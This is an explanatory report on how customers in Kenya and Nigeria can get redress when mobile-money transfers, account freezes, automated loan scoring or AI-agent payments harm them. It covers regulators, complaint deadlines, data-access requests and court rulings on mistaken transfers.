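# Redress when automated systems cause harm in mobile money and digital lending: Kenya and Nigeria

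## How software moves, freezes and lends money in Kenya and Nigeria

Mobile money is electronic money that a licensed company issues and records in a wallet tied to a phone number. Digital credit is a small loan that a customer applies for, receives and repays on a phone, often within minutes and without speaking to anyone. People in Kenya and Nigeria use both for rent, school fees, shopping and help to relatives, and software carries out nearly every step. It moves the money once the customer has typed a PIN, and it can block an account after a suspicious-looking payment or turn down a loan application. Any of these actions can harm a customer who did nothing wrong, and redress means putting that harm right.

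The provider is the licensed bank, mobile-money issuer, payment company or lender that deals directly with the customer. A vendor supplies the provider with software, models, hosting or scoring, and usually has no contract with the customer.

### The size of the two markets

Kenya had 54 million mobile-money subscriptions in June 2026, 13.2% more than a year earlier, according to Techweez's *Mobile Money Accounts Hit 54 Million as M-Pesa Holds 88.8% Share* (2026). That is slightly more than one per resident, since some people hold several. M-Pesa, which the telephone company Safaricom runs, has 88.8% of these subscriptions, or about 48 million. The number of people who rely on M-Pesa is probably closer to the 40 million monthly active customers reported in allAfrica's *Kenya: Number of ATMs Falls Amid Shift to Digital Banking* (2026).

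Lending is growing much faster than the number of wallets. The Central Bank of Kenya (CBK) has licensed 281 digital lenders and received more than 900 applications since March 2022, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026). Capital FM's *CBK: Digital loans nearly double to Sh110.1bn in 2025* (2026) reports that licensed lenders held KSh110.1 billion of loans at the end of 2025. The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026) puts outstanding digital loans at KSh153.8 billion by June 2026, double the figure a year earlier. For August, Capital FM reports 9.6 million loans worth KSh165.1 billion. It describes these as loans issued, but the figure probably measures loans still outstanding, because it fits the trend in the other two. Either way, the loans are small, averaging about KSh17,000. Business Daily's *Average digital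 loan jumps to Sh16,341* links the rise in average loan size to borrowing for food and fees.

Most Nigerian digital payments run between bank accounts, so the closest equivalent to Kenya's wallet count is the number of people with a bank verification number (BVN), an identity number that links a person to all of their accounts. More than 66 million people have a BVN, according to TechCabal's *Beyond financial inclusion, Nigeria's central bank is chasing regional payments leadership*. According to TechCabal's *The CBN has a big plan for payments by 2028* (2026), over 320 million accounts are linked to a BVN, or nearly five per person. Electronic payments came to ₦1.2 quadrillion in 2025, yet only 52% of adults actively use digital payments. Non-bank lending apps in Nigeria need approval from the consumer protection commission, not the central bank, and the commission publishes a list of approved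 apps.

### How a transfer works

M-Pesa is the simpler case because one company, Safaricom, keeps the records for both sender and recipient. A customer hands cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, and Safaricom adds the same amount to the customer's wallet. To send money, the customer opens the M-Pesa menu or app, enters a phone number and an amount, checks the name that appears, and types a PIN. Safaricom's system checks the PIN, the balance and the transfer limits. If everything passes, it lowers one balance, raises the other and texts both people a receipt with a transaction code. Paying a business works the same way, except that the customer enters the business's Till or PayBill number.

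Safaricom does not own the cash behind the wallets. A separate trustee company holds it in commercial banks on the customers' behalf, so that the money would survive if Safaricom failed. The trust does not help a customer who has paid the wrong person, because the payment changes only the record of who owns which part of the money, not the total in the bank.

There is also no waiting period in which the sender can cancel. The transfer is complete within seconds, and the recipient can then withdraw the money as cash from an agent. The sender can get it back only through a reversal, a separate transaction in which the provider returns the money to the sender's account.

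In Nigeria a transfer usually involves at least three organisations. The customer opens a bank app or a wallet such as OPay, chooses the recipient's bank and enters an account number. The app sends a query through NIBSS, the company that runs the country's interbank payment switch, and displays the account holder's name. Once the customer enters a PIN, the sending bank debits the account and sends a message through NIBSS, and the receiving bank credits the recipient. The banks settle with each other afterwards. This design lets a customer of any bank pay a customer of any other in seconds. However, one bank may debit the sender while the other never credits the recipient, a failure that a single ledger mostly avoids, and each bank may then blame the other. Nigerian mobile-money operators, like Safaricom, keep the money behind their wallets in accounts at commercial banks.

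### How a phone loan works

When someone applies for a phone loan, the lender collects their identity details and, depending on the product, a history of their mobile-money transactions, their past loans with the same lender, information from the phone itself, and a report from a credit reference bureau (a licensed company that keeps borrowers' repayment records and sells reports to lenders). Software uses this data to calculate a score that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The score sets a limit, the largest sum the lender will offer, which is zero for many applicants. If the customer accepts an offer, the money arrives in their wallet or bank account almost at once.

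Repayment is often automatic too. Fuliza, an overdraft that Safaricom offers with two Kenyan banks, deducts what the customer owes from the next money that reaches the wallet. Nigerian lending apps commonly ask the borrower to link a debit card or bank account and collect from it on the due date. Under the Global Standing Instruction, a central bank scheme in force since 2020, a Nigerian bank can recover a defaulted loan from the borrower's accounts at other banks. A mistake about what someone owes can therefore empty an account unrelated to the loan.

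### Fixed rules, statistical models and AI agents

A fixed rule is an instruction that a person has written in advance, such as to lock a wallet after several wrong PINs, refuse any transfer above the daily limit, or reject an applicant with an unpaid loan. The same facts always give the same result, so a provider can explain the outcome by pointing to the rule.

Developers fit a statistical model to many past loans or payments with known outcomes. The model then gives each new case a number, such as the chance of default or fraud. The provider chooses a cutoff, and the software acts on every case beyond it. Suppose a lender charges KSh80 on a loan of KSh1,000 and recovers nothing from people who default. It breaks even when 7.4% of borrowers default (80 divided by 1,080). If it sets its cutoff there, it will refuse an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying, a decision that depends on the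 lender's margins as much as on the applicant.

A different problem with fraud models is that fraud is rare, so most of the payments they flag can be honest. Nigeria lost ₦25.85 billion to digital payment fraud in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *CBN Officials Urge Nigerian Banks to Limit AI-Agent Access* (2026). That is about ₦2 in every ₦100,000 of the ₦1.2 quadrillion in electronic payments. In an invented example that is generous to the model, 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and the model catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of the honest ones. It flags 90 fraudulent payments and 999 honest ones, so about eleven in twelve flags fall on customers who did nothing wrong.

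An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a multi-step task, such as a payment, without approval at each step. Many statistical models count as artificial intelligence, and banks describe them that way, but a model that scores loan applications is not an agent. It produces a score, which the provider's system then uses as the provider configured it to.

### Which software acts today

The customer usually starts and approves a transfer, even when a fraudster has talked them into it, and software carries it out using fixed rules. A fraud model may screen the payment, but it doesn't choose the recipient or the amount.

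A fixed rule, a fraud model, or a person acting on a court order or a complaint can trigger a freeze, which blocks some or all movements of money in an account. In Nigeria, a block called "post no debit" lets customers receive money but not spend it. *3 Reasons Mobile Money Programs Have a $1.7 Trillion Problem* (Vota, 2026) describes financial technology companies whose models flag unusual behaviour within milliseconds. Typical triggers are odd timing, unusual amounts and a new device, and Vota points out that a first-time rural user is likely to show all of these. People who use mobile money through dialled menus on a basic phone also send none of the signals that a smartphone app provides, so a model has less data to clear them. How often this leads to wrongful freezes is unknown. Vota found no published audit of false alarms, broken down by gender, place or frequency of use, for any major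 African mobile-money system.

AI models will probably trigger more freezes in Nigeria. In June 2026 the Central Bank of Nigeria (CBN) launched a national payments plan, *Payments System Vision 2028*, which lists consumer protection among its aims. The plan also calls on all banks, financial technology companies and mobile-money operators to monitor transactions in real time with AI, according to ITEdgeNews' *CBN Mandates AI and Machine Learning to Cut Payment Fraud*. The plan is a strategy, so providers' obligations under it will depend on the rules the CBN issues to carry it out.

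Statistical models matter most in refusals of credit. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence in the Banking Sector* covers 125 institutions' use of AI at the end of 2024. About 66% of commercial banks and 43% of digital lenders had adopted it. Among adopters, 65% used it for credit risk, the most common use, and 40% used it for fraud. TechTrends' *How AI Credit Risk Scoring in Kenya Is Changing Who Gets Loans* puts the credit-scoring share at 80% for digital lenders and 45% for commercial banks. Those percentages make sense only as shares of the institutions that already used AI. On that reading, about 24 of the 70 digital lenders surveyed, or roughly a third, scored borrowers with AI.

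The other two thirds, which answered "no", may still automate lending decisions with a simple scoring formula or a list of fixed rules, and customers would notice no difference. The survey is nearly two years old, and *CBK Report Shows Kenyan Banks Are Quietly Turning Into Fintechs* (Sama, 2026) describes banks that have kept adopting AI since. The survey also found that none of Kenya's three credit reference bureaus used AI, so an error in a bureau's report is more likely to come from bad data supplied by a lender than from a bad prediction.

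### Where AI agents stand in late 2026

Among products for ordinary M-Pesa customers, Safaricom's AI Pay comes closest to an AI agent. *Safaricom AI Pay Lets M-PESA Users Scan Receipts to Pay* (Ngugi, 2026) explains that the customer scans a printed or handwritten receipt in Safaricom's app, and the software fills in the Till or PayBill number and the amount on the payment screen. The customer then approves the payment with a PIN or fingerprint, as with any other M-Pesa payment. Because no money moves without this approval, AI Pay is not an AI agent in the sense used here. If it misread a digit, the money could still go to the wrong business, but the case would look much like an ordinary typing error, with the customer's approval on record.

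The CBK is exploring the use of AI agents. Its director of research, Robert Mudida, said in November 2026 that agents offered opportunities in areas such as payments but also "great dangers", according to allAfrica's *Kenya: CBK Explores Use of AI Agents in Banking Operations* (2026). He said the bank was going slowly and would keep human oversight of decisions. His remarks don't give providers permission to use agents on customers' wallets or set rules for customers who use their own agents. In Nigeria, CBN officials urged banks the same month to limit AI agents' access, EconoTimes reported.

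### Five forms of redress and six regulators

Redress takes five forms, and a customer may need more than one.

- Reversal returns a completed transfer to the sender's account.
- Correction changes a wrong record or undoes a wrong decision, for example by deleting a false default or lifting a freeze.
- Explanation tells the customer what happened and why. It is often what the customer needs before asking for anything else, and not every provider can give it: in the Central Bank of Kenya survey, only 56% of institutions using AI had taken measures to make their models explainable.
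- Compensation pays the customer for a loss or for distress.
- A penalty punishes the wrongdoer. The money normally goes to the state, so a large fine may leave the customer no better off.

In most payment and loan disputes, the customer complains to the provider first, within deadlines that differ between the two countries. Courts in both countries can award damages. Both countries' data protection laws also restrict automated decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Six public bodies other than the courts can also act.

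- The Central Bank of Kenya (CBK) licenses banks, payment companies and, under section 59(2) of its governing Act, digital lenders, as its *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) sets out; it can penalise them and suspend or revoke their licences.
- Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) can order a company to correct or erase personal data, fine it, and order it to compensate the person harmed.
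- The Competition Authority of Kenya (CAK) can order a business to stop misleading or unconscionable treatment of consumers and to remedy it, and can impose a financial penalty.
- The Central Bank of Nigeria (CBN) can direct a bank or mobile-money operator to refund a customer, and can fine it or withdraw its licence.
- Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) can order a business to end an abusive practice and compensate consumers, and can fine a lending app or withdraw its approval.
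- The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) can order a company to remedy a breach of the data protection law, compensate the person affected and pay a penalty.

Kenya's part of this list may change. The CBK has proposed a new National Payment System Bill with stronger consumer protections (Techweez, *New Payment Bill Wants to Force Banks and M-PESA to Open Up*, 2026), but it is a draft and gives customers no rights yet.

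## Finding out which system acted and where to complain first

A customer who has lost money, or access to it, rarely knows which software acted or which company runs it. The phone message names a product, but the provider behind that product may have acted on an instruction from a lender, another bank or a fraudster. The customer can complain before working this out, but needs to save the evidence promptly and reach the right provider in time, which in Kenya means within fifteen days.

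### The first hour

The transaction code matters most because it lets the provider's staff find the payment. In Kenya, *The National Payment System Regulations, 2014* (Kenya Gazette, 2014) are in force and require the payer's provider to supply a reference for each payment, the payee's details, the amount and the date. M-Pesa sends these by text. In Nigeria, the equivalent for a transfer between banks is the session ID, a 30-digit number on the receipt that identifies the payment on the NIBSS switch.

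The customer should then take screenshots of anything that may disappear, such as a loan offer, an error message on a frozen account, or a fraudster's messages with the number visible. If an AI agent made the payment, the customer should save the instruction they gave it and its activity log in the same folder. It also helps to write a short note the same day of what the customer was doing just before the loss, with times.

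If the money went to a stranger, the customer should phone the provider as soon as the code is safe, because the recipient can withdraw cash within minutes. If someone else may know the PIN, the customer should change it on the same call.

### Naming the provider and the cause

An app's brand name often differs from the name of the company that holds the licence. Under section 12 of Kenya's *National Payment System Act* (Kenya Law, 2011), only an authorised company may run a payment service, and the 2014 Regulations require the CBK to keep a public register of authorised companies. The CBK also publishes a list of licensed digital lenders, and Nigeria's consumer protection commission (FCCPC) lists approved lending apps. If the company is not on any of these lists, its internal complaints process is probably worthless, and the customer should go straight to the regulator and the police.

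A loan taken through a mobile wallet usually involves two companies. Regulation 45 bars e-money issuers from lending unless they are banks or similar institutions, so Safaricom runs the wallet while a bank or licensed lender owns the debt.

The next step is to establish who approved the transaction. If nobody did, the likely cause is the provider's own system, for example a double debit or an automatic loan collection from the wrong person. If the customer was tricked into approving it, the cause is a third party's fraud. A thief with the PIN, or an AI agent acting with the customer's credentials, leaves a record that looks like an ordinary approval, so a provider's reply that "the correct PIN was used" doesn't establish who used it.

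That reply still carries legal weight in Kenya. Regulation 28(5) makes a provider liable for payments made without the customer's knowledge, but the provider's contract may exclude that liability if the provider proves that the customer was at fault or shows "at first glance" that the legitimate customer gave the instruction. Contrary evidence, such as a SIM card that lost signal that day or an unfamiliar device on the account, is therefore important. Customers should also report only what they know, because the provider will note a guess made on the first call, such as "maybe I told someone my PIN", and may later use it as proof of fault.

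### A complaint that leaves a trace

A phone call can stop a payment, but a written complaint is easier to prove later. It should give the transaction code, time and amount, a plain account of what happened, and the redress the customer wants.

In Kenya the provider must acknowledge every complaint, handle it for free and help any customer who asks for help filing one. It doesn't have to issue a reference number, because regulation 40 lists one only as something the complaints process "may include". The customer should ask for one anyway and, if none comes, send a follow-up message recording the date and time of the complaint and the staff member's name. Logged complaints also reach the CBK indirectly, because each provider must report its resolved and outstanding complaints to it every month.

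Nigeria's rules on acknowledging complaints are firmer. Tribune Online reports that a bank must acknowledge a complaint within 24 hours and provide a tracking number, contact details, an expected resolution date and the options for escalation. Nairametrics (2019) reported that the CBN had warned it would fine banks ₦2 million for failing to acknowledge complaints.

The customer should also ask for an account statement covering the day of the loss and the weeks before it. Kenyan providers must supply one on request, and regulation 35 bars them from charging for information they owe customers.

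### Using a personal data request to get evidence

A receipt or statement proves that a payment happened but doesn't show why. Regulation 29 requires Kenyan providers to keep a full audit trail of each transfer and to hold their records for at least seven years, but it doesn't give customers the right to see that trail. Data protection law provides much of that access, because records about an identifiable customer are personal data, and people in both Kenya and Nigeria can demand a copy of theirs.

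The request works best as a separate letter, sent on the same day as the complaint, so that staff can't treat an answer to one as an answer to both. It should ask for:

- the decision or transaction, and the exact time at which the system recorded it;
- the data the system used, and where each item came from;
- any score or fraud flag, and the rule or main reasons behind the outcome;
- whether a person reviewed the decision before it took effect, and when;
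- log-in, device and SIM-change records for the days around the loss;
- the names of other companies that supplied or received the data.

The answer on human review can decide whether the legal limits on automated decisions apply.

In Kenya, section 26 of the Data Protection Act of 2019 gives the right of access, and the Act's 2021 general regulations require the company to comply within seven days, free of charge. That is within the fifteen-day complaint period, but the customer should complain without waiting for the answer. Section 34 of the Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023 entitles a person to a copy without unreasonable delay but sets no number of days. A Nigerian customer should therefore give a date for the reply in the letter, and an adviser should check whether the data protection commission (NDPC) has since set a limit through its directives.

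The company can withhold some information. It should not hand over other people's data, so a sender will see the recipient's name on a receipt but will normally need a court order or a police request to get the recipient's account history. In both countries, anti-money-laundering laws forbid a provider to tell customers that it has reported them as suspicious, so customers may not learn why their accounts were frozen. A lender will probably also refuse to release its scoring formula as a trade secret, but that does not justify withholding the applicant's own score and the data used to calculate it.

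If a company ignores the request, the customer can complain to the data protection commissioner (ODPC) in Kenya or the NDPC in Nigeria. The ODPC has up to ninety days to conclude a complaint under section 56 of the 2019 Act, which is too slow to help with a payment dispute already under way.

### The ladder in Kenya

Regulations 39 and 40 of the 2014 Regulations set the steps and time limits for payment complaints. A customer must file with the provider within fifteen days of the problem. The provider must resolve the complaint within thirty days of filing and tell the customer the outcome. A dissatisfied customer may appeal to the CBK.

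The fifteen days for complaining run from the event, even if the customer discovers it later. The Regulations don't expressly bar late complaints, so one is still worth filing, but the delay gives the provider an easy reason to refuse. Regulation 40 sets no deadline for the appeal or for the CBK's decision. It provides for appeals against a "decision" and doesn't address providers that never respond. However, missing the thirty-day deadline is itself a breach, so the customer can report it to the CBK with proof of the filing date.

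Customers can't use the dispute procedure in section 21 of the Act, although a search for the word "disputes" leads to it. The procedure allows ninety days to object, followed by mediation and arbitration, but it covers only banks and other participants in the settlement system who disagree with the CBK.

When a payment involves two providers, the sender's provider is not liable to the sender under regulation 28(3) if it can prove that it passed the transfer correctly to the second provider. This gives it a reason to blame the other firm, but it must have the proof. The customer should ask for that proof in writing, because it also shows which firm last held the money.

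A complaint goes to the CBK before it goes to court, because Kenyan judges often turn away claimants who have skipped a remedy that a statute provides. According to Radio Generation's *CBK sets timeline for digital fraud compensation rules*, the CBK called the lack of a clear way for users to seek redress a critical gap and planned to issue compensation guidelines for fraud victims by the end of 2026.

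The draft National Payment System Bill could replace the whole complaints process, because it would repeal the current Act. Public comments on the bill closed on 9 October 2026 (*Kenya National Payment System Bill, 2026 proposes comprehensive overhaul*, 2026). The fifteen-day and thirty-day limits still apply until Parliament passes it.

### The ladder in Nigeria

The main rules of the Central Bank of Nigeria (CBN) are the Consumer Protection Regulations, which it sent to banks and to other financial and non-bank financial institutions on 20 December 2019 under the circular *Issuance of Consumer Protection Regulations* (Central Bank of Nigeria, 2019). The customer complains to the institution first. The CBN's web page *Complaint Lodgment* gives the institution two weeks, or thirty days for complaints about excess charges and loans. After that, the customer may write to the CBN's consumer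 protection department by email or at any CBN office. Legit.ng's *CBN Shares 6 Steps on How Nigerians Can Escalate Unresolved Bank Complaints* adds that a customer who is dissatisfied with an answer received within the two weeks can also escalate.

A guide from the Central Bank of Nigeria (2022) lets customers escalate sooner if the bank has not acknowledged their complaint within three days or has not issued a tracking number. This is probably consistent with the 24-hour rule, since the bank has a day to comply and the CBN will step in after three.

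Otherwise, going to the CBN early wastes time, because its department takes complaints only after the institution has failed to resolve them. The CBN's published steps include no general deadline for complaining like Kenya's fifteen days, but a fraud refund scheme can set its own, so reporting the same day is safest. The 2019 rules also set no deadline for the CBN's department to decide a complaint.

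The CBN's complaints process covers the institutions it licenses. A borrower with a complaint about a non-bank lending app should complain first to the lender and then to the FCCPC. If the lender took money from a bank account without permission, the borrower should also complain to the bank.

All the time limits below are in force. "Day 15" means fifteen days after the event, and the other limits run from the day the customer files.

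| Harm | Kenya: first door and deadline | Kenya: next door | Nigeria: first door and deadline | Nigeria: next door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, failed or fraudulent transfer | Wallet provider or bank that sent it; file by day 15, answer in 30 days | CBK | Bank or wallet that sent it; report the same day, answer in 2 weeks | CBN |
| Payment by the customer's own AI agent | Provider that made the payment; file by day 15, answer in 30 days | CBK | Provider that made the payment; answer in 2 weeks | CBN |
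| Frozen wallet or account | Provider that applied the freeze; file by day 15, answer in 30 days | CBK | Provider that applied the freeze; answer in 2 weeks | CBN |
| Debit for a loan never requested | Wallet provider by day 15, answer in 30 days; lender on the same day | CBK | Bank, 30 days for loan complaints; lending app on the same day | CBN for the bank, FCCPC for the app |
| Company ignores a personal data request | The company; 7 days to comply | ODPC, 90 days to conclude | The company; no fixed number of days in the Act | NDPC |

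### What Kenya's new framework would change

Seven Kenyan regulators, including the CBK and the competition authority, wrote *The Financial Consumer Protection Framework for Kenya (Draft)* (2026) to apply one set of standards to banks, wallets, lenders, insurers and pension schemes. The draft is dated March 2026, and the CBK's *Invitation for Comments from the Public* (2026) set 28 April as the deadline for comments.

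The draft's complaint rules are stronger than the 2014 rules on process but weaker on time. Providers would have to give every complaint a unique reference number on receipt, explain the reasons for the outcome, and tell the customer which regulator to approach next. Their complaints units would need independence from the rest of the business and the authority to decide cases. But the draft sets no limit in days. Providers would have to acknowledge complaints "promptly" and resolve them on the spot or as soon as reasonably practicable, within whatever limits each regulator sets. If regulators applied that wording without keeping the thirty-day rule, customers would lose the only fixed deadline they can hold a provider to.

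The draft would also make complaining to the wrong regulator less of a setback. A regulator that receives a complaint outside its mandate would have to give the customer guidance, but would not have to forward the complaint. Regulators could jointly decide a complaint that falls within several mandates. If a customer alleges that a payment was a mistake, the provider would have to prove otherwise.

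The regulators launched the framework on 27 November 2026, according to AiSeek's *Kenya's regulators adopt stability agenda and launch consumer protection framework* (2026), an automated summary of a CBK announcement. The summary mentions no accompanying legislation, and the CBK's list, *Legislation and Guidelines*, still shows the framework as a draft. Under the March text, regulators would revise their rules to match the framework, and providers would work towards its standards. Customers can quote the framework in a complaint, but it probably gives them no right that a court would enforce until a regulator writes it into binding rules.

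CIO Africa reports that a separate CBK draft would require lenders that take no deposits to acknowledge and resolve complaints within set times, and would make them answerable for their agents. The CBK also still lists this one as a draft.

### A loan the customer never requested

Suppose that Wanjiru, an M-Pesa user, receives KSh4,000 from her brother on Tuesday 1 December 2026. Seconds later, KSh2,300 leaves her wallet to repay a loan she has never heard of. She saves the texts about both transactions, finds the lender named in the second one on the CBK's list, and requests a statement for the past three months.

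Wanjiru's wallet statement distinguishes between the possible causes. If no loan money had reached her wallet, the lender would probably have paid someone else or recorded another person's debt against her number. But the statement shows KSh2,000 arriving on 27 October and leaving within the minute for an unknown number, so someone else was using her wallet.

The fifteen days for complaining about the October transfer ended on 11 November, before she knew about the transfer. The December debit is a separate event, and she can complain about it until 16 December. Her complaint to Safaricom should therefore start with the 1 December debit as a payment made without her knowledge, then describe the October transfers as the cause and ask Safaricom to investigate those too. Safaricom may still treat the October part as late.

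She files the same day and writes to the lender to dispute the debt and ask it to stop collecting. She also sends each company a data request, with an answer due by 8 December. She asks Safaricom for records of SIM changes, devices and PIN approvals around 27 October. She asks the lender when the application arrived, which identity details came with it, and whether anyone checked them.

Her most likely mistake is to write to the wrong regulator and wait. For a disputed wallet payment, the 2014 Regulations send the customer to the provider and then to the CBK, and they don't pause the fifteen-day period while another office has her letter. The Communications Authority seems a natural choice because Safaricom is a telephone company, and even *The Financial Consumer Protection Framework* (Mburugu, 2026), a commentary on the draft, places mobile money under that authority. According to the commentary,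 one M-Pesa transaction can also involve payments, credit and data processing, each with a different regulator.

Suppose she gets it right, and both companies reply. Safaricom writes that it deducted the money on the lender's instruction, and the lender writes that someone approved the loan with the correct PIN. Both statements can be true, but neither identifies who typed the PIN. The data Safaricom sends shows a replacement SIM issued on 26 October, the day before the loan, while Wanjiru was still using her old one. She sends that record to both firms and asks each to say in writing whether it still holds her responsible.

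Safaricom's thirty days end on 31 December. If the money is not back by then, she can complain to the CBK without first settling which firm is at fault, because it supervises both. She can send one letter enclosing the two complaints with their reference numbers, the two replies, the statement and the SIM record.

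## Getting money back after a wrong, failed or fraudulent transfer

Unlike Wanjiru, many customers who want money back approved the payment they are disputing. They may have entered the wrong number, been tricked by a fraudster, or had the payment fail partway. Different rules cover each case, but the customer's chances always depend heavily on whether the money is still in the recipient's account when a provider acts.

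### A wrong number on M-Pesa

The sender starts the reversal, usually by forwarding the M-Pesa confirmation message to 456 or phoning Safaricom. If the money is still in the recipient's wallet, Safaricom can hold it while it deals with the request. If the recipient has withdrawn it, Safaricom has nothing to return, and the sender has to pursue the recipient or, in some cases, a bank. In practice, the sender has only the few minutes it takes the recipient to reach an agent. The fifteen-day limit in the 2014 Regulations applies to a complaint about how Safaricom handled the request, not to the request itself.

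Payments to businesses are harder to reverse. Safaricom requires additional verification before it reverses a payment to a Till or PayBill number, according to Ghanamma's *Sent Money to the Wrong M-Pesa Till or Paybill* (2026). Without this check, a dishonest customer could collect the goods and then report the payment as a mistake. Some of these numbers pay into bank accounts, in which case Safaricom no longer holds the money and can only pass the reversal request to the bank.

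A recipient who objects can usually stop a reversal. In a High Court case over a mistaken transfer of KSh364,000 (Kenya Law, 2023), the sender's bank asked the receiving bank to return the money, and the receiving bank replied that its customer had refused. The transfer went through Pesalink, which links Kenyan banks, but a sender would probably get a similar answer from Safaricom.

If the recipient of a mistaken transfer refuses to return it, the sender can sue, because Kenyan courts treat money paid by mistake as repayable. Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 makes it an offence to deliberately keep an electronic payment received in error, and a police report may persuade the recipient to return the money.

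Money sent to a wrong number can also be taken automatically to repay the recipient's debt. Eunice Nganga sent KSh2,700 to a wrong number on 4 September 2024 and requested a reversal almost immediately, according to TV47's *Woman sues Safaricom for declining to refund her KSh2700*. Safaricom declined because the recipient owed money on Fuliza, the M-Pesa overdraft, which had automatically taken the transfer. Nganga petitioned the High Court, calling the policy unfair and arbitrary.

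Her argument looks strong on whether the money could be returned. Safaricom can't get money back once a recipient has withdrawn it as cash, but here it went to the companies behind the overdraft. They could cancel the repayment and restore the stranger's debt, and nobody would lose anything they were entitled to. A customer who gets the same refusal can ask Safaricom in writing which company received the money, then ask that company to return it.

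### What a bank must do once it knows of the mistake

Courts have gone further where the money reached a bank account. Sammy Kamonjo Kiburi, an advocate in Nakuru, sent KSh2,050 to the wrong PayBill number at Kenya Commercial Bank (KCB) on 12 February 2023. Safaricom referred him to the bank. He phoned within minutes, and the bank gave him a reference number and said he would have his money within seven days. KCB's head office passed the complaint to its Chuka branch, which held the recipient's account. The next day, before the branch locked the account, the recipient moved the money to a mobile number and withdrew it.

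The Small Claims Court ordered KCB to pay Kiburi the KSh2,050 with interest and costs, and the bank lost its appeal to the High Court, according to Mwanaspoti's *Banks to protect disputed funds after payment errors*. Justice Joseph Sergon agreed with KCB that it couldn't reverse the transfer without the recipient's consent. But he ruled that once the bank knew of the mistake, it had to take "reasonable steps to prevent the dissipation of the funds". KCB produced no evidence of what it had done between the complaint and the withdrawal.

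KCB also argued that Kiburi had caused his own loss by entering the wrong number. The judge rejected this because Kiburi had acted reasonably by reporting the mistake quickly. The judge also rejected the bank's claim that confidentiality justified its refusal to name the recipient. KCB's own witness admitted in cross-examination that the bank should have named the recipient immediately. A sender can therefore press a bank for the recipient's identity, though not for the account history.

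An earlier ruling is harder on banks. Alice Wanja sent KSh50,600 by M-Pesa to the wrong account at Kingdom Bank on 15 August 2022, according to the law firm ALN, and Safaricom told her a day later that it had referred the matter to the bank. According to Afriwise's *What the Decision in Kingdom Bank Limited v Alice Wanja (2024) means*, the bank argued that its customer had withdrawn the money before the bank heard of the mistake, and that it couldn't debit him without his consent. The bank was still ordered to reimburse her. The High Court upheld the order on 15 March 2024 and requires banks to show that they took all the "necessary steps in recalling the money", as Nation reported.

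The KCB ruling is probably the safer one to rely on, because it's hard to say what steps would recall money that has already gone. It ties liability to when the bank received the complaint, which a customer can prove. The High Court took the same approach to fraud on 2 July 2026, when it dismissed an appeal by Family Bank. According to the consumer federation COFEK, the bank was liable because it failed to act after a customer reported that fraudsters were draining her account.

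These High Court rulings bind the Small Claims Court, but another High Court judge could decide differently. They also concern banks, not Safaricom's own wallets. The reasoning should also apply to Safaricom, because it controls the recipient's wallet directly and has no distant branch to consult. However, a customer who relies on that reasoning against Safaricom is making a new argument.

Kiburi spent about three years recovering KSh2,050, and he was able to represent himself. Few customers will go that far, so the rulings are most useful when cited in a letter to the bank. The sender should phone the bank, then write to it the same day, giving the time of the call and asking it to hold the disputed amount, name the recipient and provide a record of each step it takes. The hold should cover only that amount, since the recipient may have done nothing wrong. The same letter works if an AI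 agent entered the number, although the parties may then disagree about who approved the payment.

Nyarangi reports in *Senators seek easy, faster reversal for money sent to wrong recipient* that Kenyan senators want a faster process, citing consumer losses, gaps in regulation and delays in recovering funds. This is still a proposal, so customers cannot enforce it yet. A faster process would have saved Kiburi's money, because the recipient took a day to withdraw it. Automatically holding the money for a short fixed period once the sender reports the mistake would probably help more than deciding reversals faster. The hold would need a penalty for false reports, or customers could use it to freeze money they owe.

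### A wrong account number in Nigeria

Nigeria's main rules are in the CBN's regulation on instant interbank transfers. The CBN issued it on 13 September 2018, and it took effect on 2 October, according to LawPavilion. It applies to commercial and microfinance banks, mobile-money operators and payment service providers, so it covers wallets as well as bank accounts.

According to press reports of the regulation, someone who sends money to the wrong account must ask for it back in writing within 14 working days, and the receiving institution must return it within one business day if the funds are still there. The reports also describe a ₦10,000 penalty for a failed payment that remains unresolved after 24 hours. An adviser should check these figures against the regulation before quoting them to a bank. The customer may not receive the ₦10,000, since penalties usually go to the regulator.

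According to those reports, the Nigerian rule gives senders 14 working days, or nearly three weeks, compared with 15 days in Kenya. The extra time helps little if the recipient spends the money on the first day. A customer should therefore send the written request within the hour, include the session ID, and ask the sending bank to confirm when it contacted the receiving bank.

The only later change to the instant-payment rules appears to be the Central Bank of Nigeria's circular of 12 March 2026, *Additional Functionalities for Instant Payment*. Afriwise's *Device Binding and Transaction Caps* confirms that it came into force on 1 July. The circular describes itself as additional guidance and doesn't mention reversals, so the 2018 rules on reversals probably still apply.

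The circular adds preventive measures. Customers can switch off instant transfers from their accounts for as long as they like, but while these are off, they must visit the institution to send money. They can also adjust their transfer limit, up to ₦25 million for an individual. A banking app can run on only one device at a time, and for the first 24 hours after activation on a new device it can send no more than ₦20,000. Institutions must also monitor incoming and outgoing payments for fraud.

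The device rules mainly stop thieves who take over an account. They do little to help someone who mistypes a number or is deceived by a fraudster, because that person is using their own phone as usual.

### A payment that fails partway

Customers often can't find out where a failed payment stopped, though it should be the simplest kind to put right because nobody else has a claim to the money. Victoria Ikenna told Anuforo (*When digital payments go wrong*, 2026) that she lost ₦20,000 buying airtime for a customer. Her account was debited, but the airtime never arrived and the payment stayed pending for weeks. She complained, and nothing happened. Another customer, Olufunke Olumuyiwa, complained about a failed ₦5,000 payment and got a refund.

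Nigerian institutions settle these disputes through a system that NIBSS runs, called the Industry Dispute Resolution Solution. It works roughly as follows.

1. The customer complains to their own bank or wallet company, which raises a dispute on the system.
2. The other institution accepts or declines the claim.
3. If it declines, either side can submit further arguments.
4. If they still disagree, they can refer the case to NIBSS for arbitration.
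5. When an institution accepts a dispute, the system's settlement reports help the two sides process the refund.

Anuforo points out that customers can't open or see a case. They also can't use the system to force another institution to pay, so they depend on their own bank to raise the dispute and argue it well. A bank may tell a customer that it is "investigating" when it hasn't raised a dispute. The complaint should therefore ask when the bank raised the dispute, how the other institution responded and, if it refused, why. The answers also help the CBN see which institution caused the delay.

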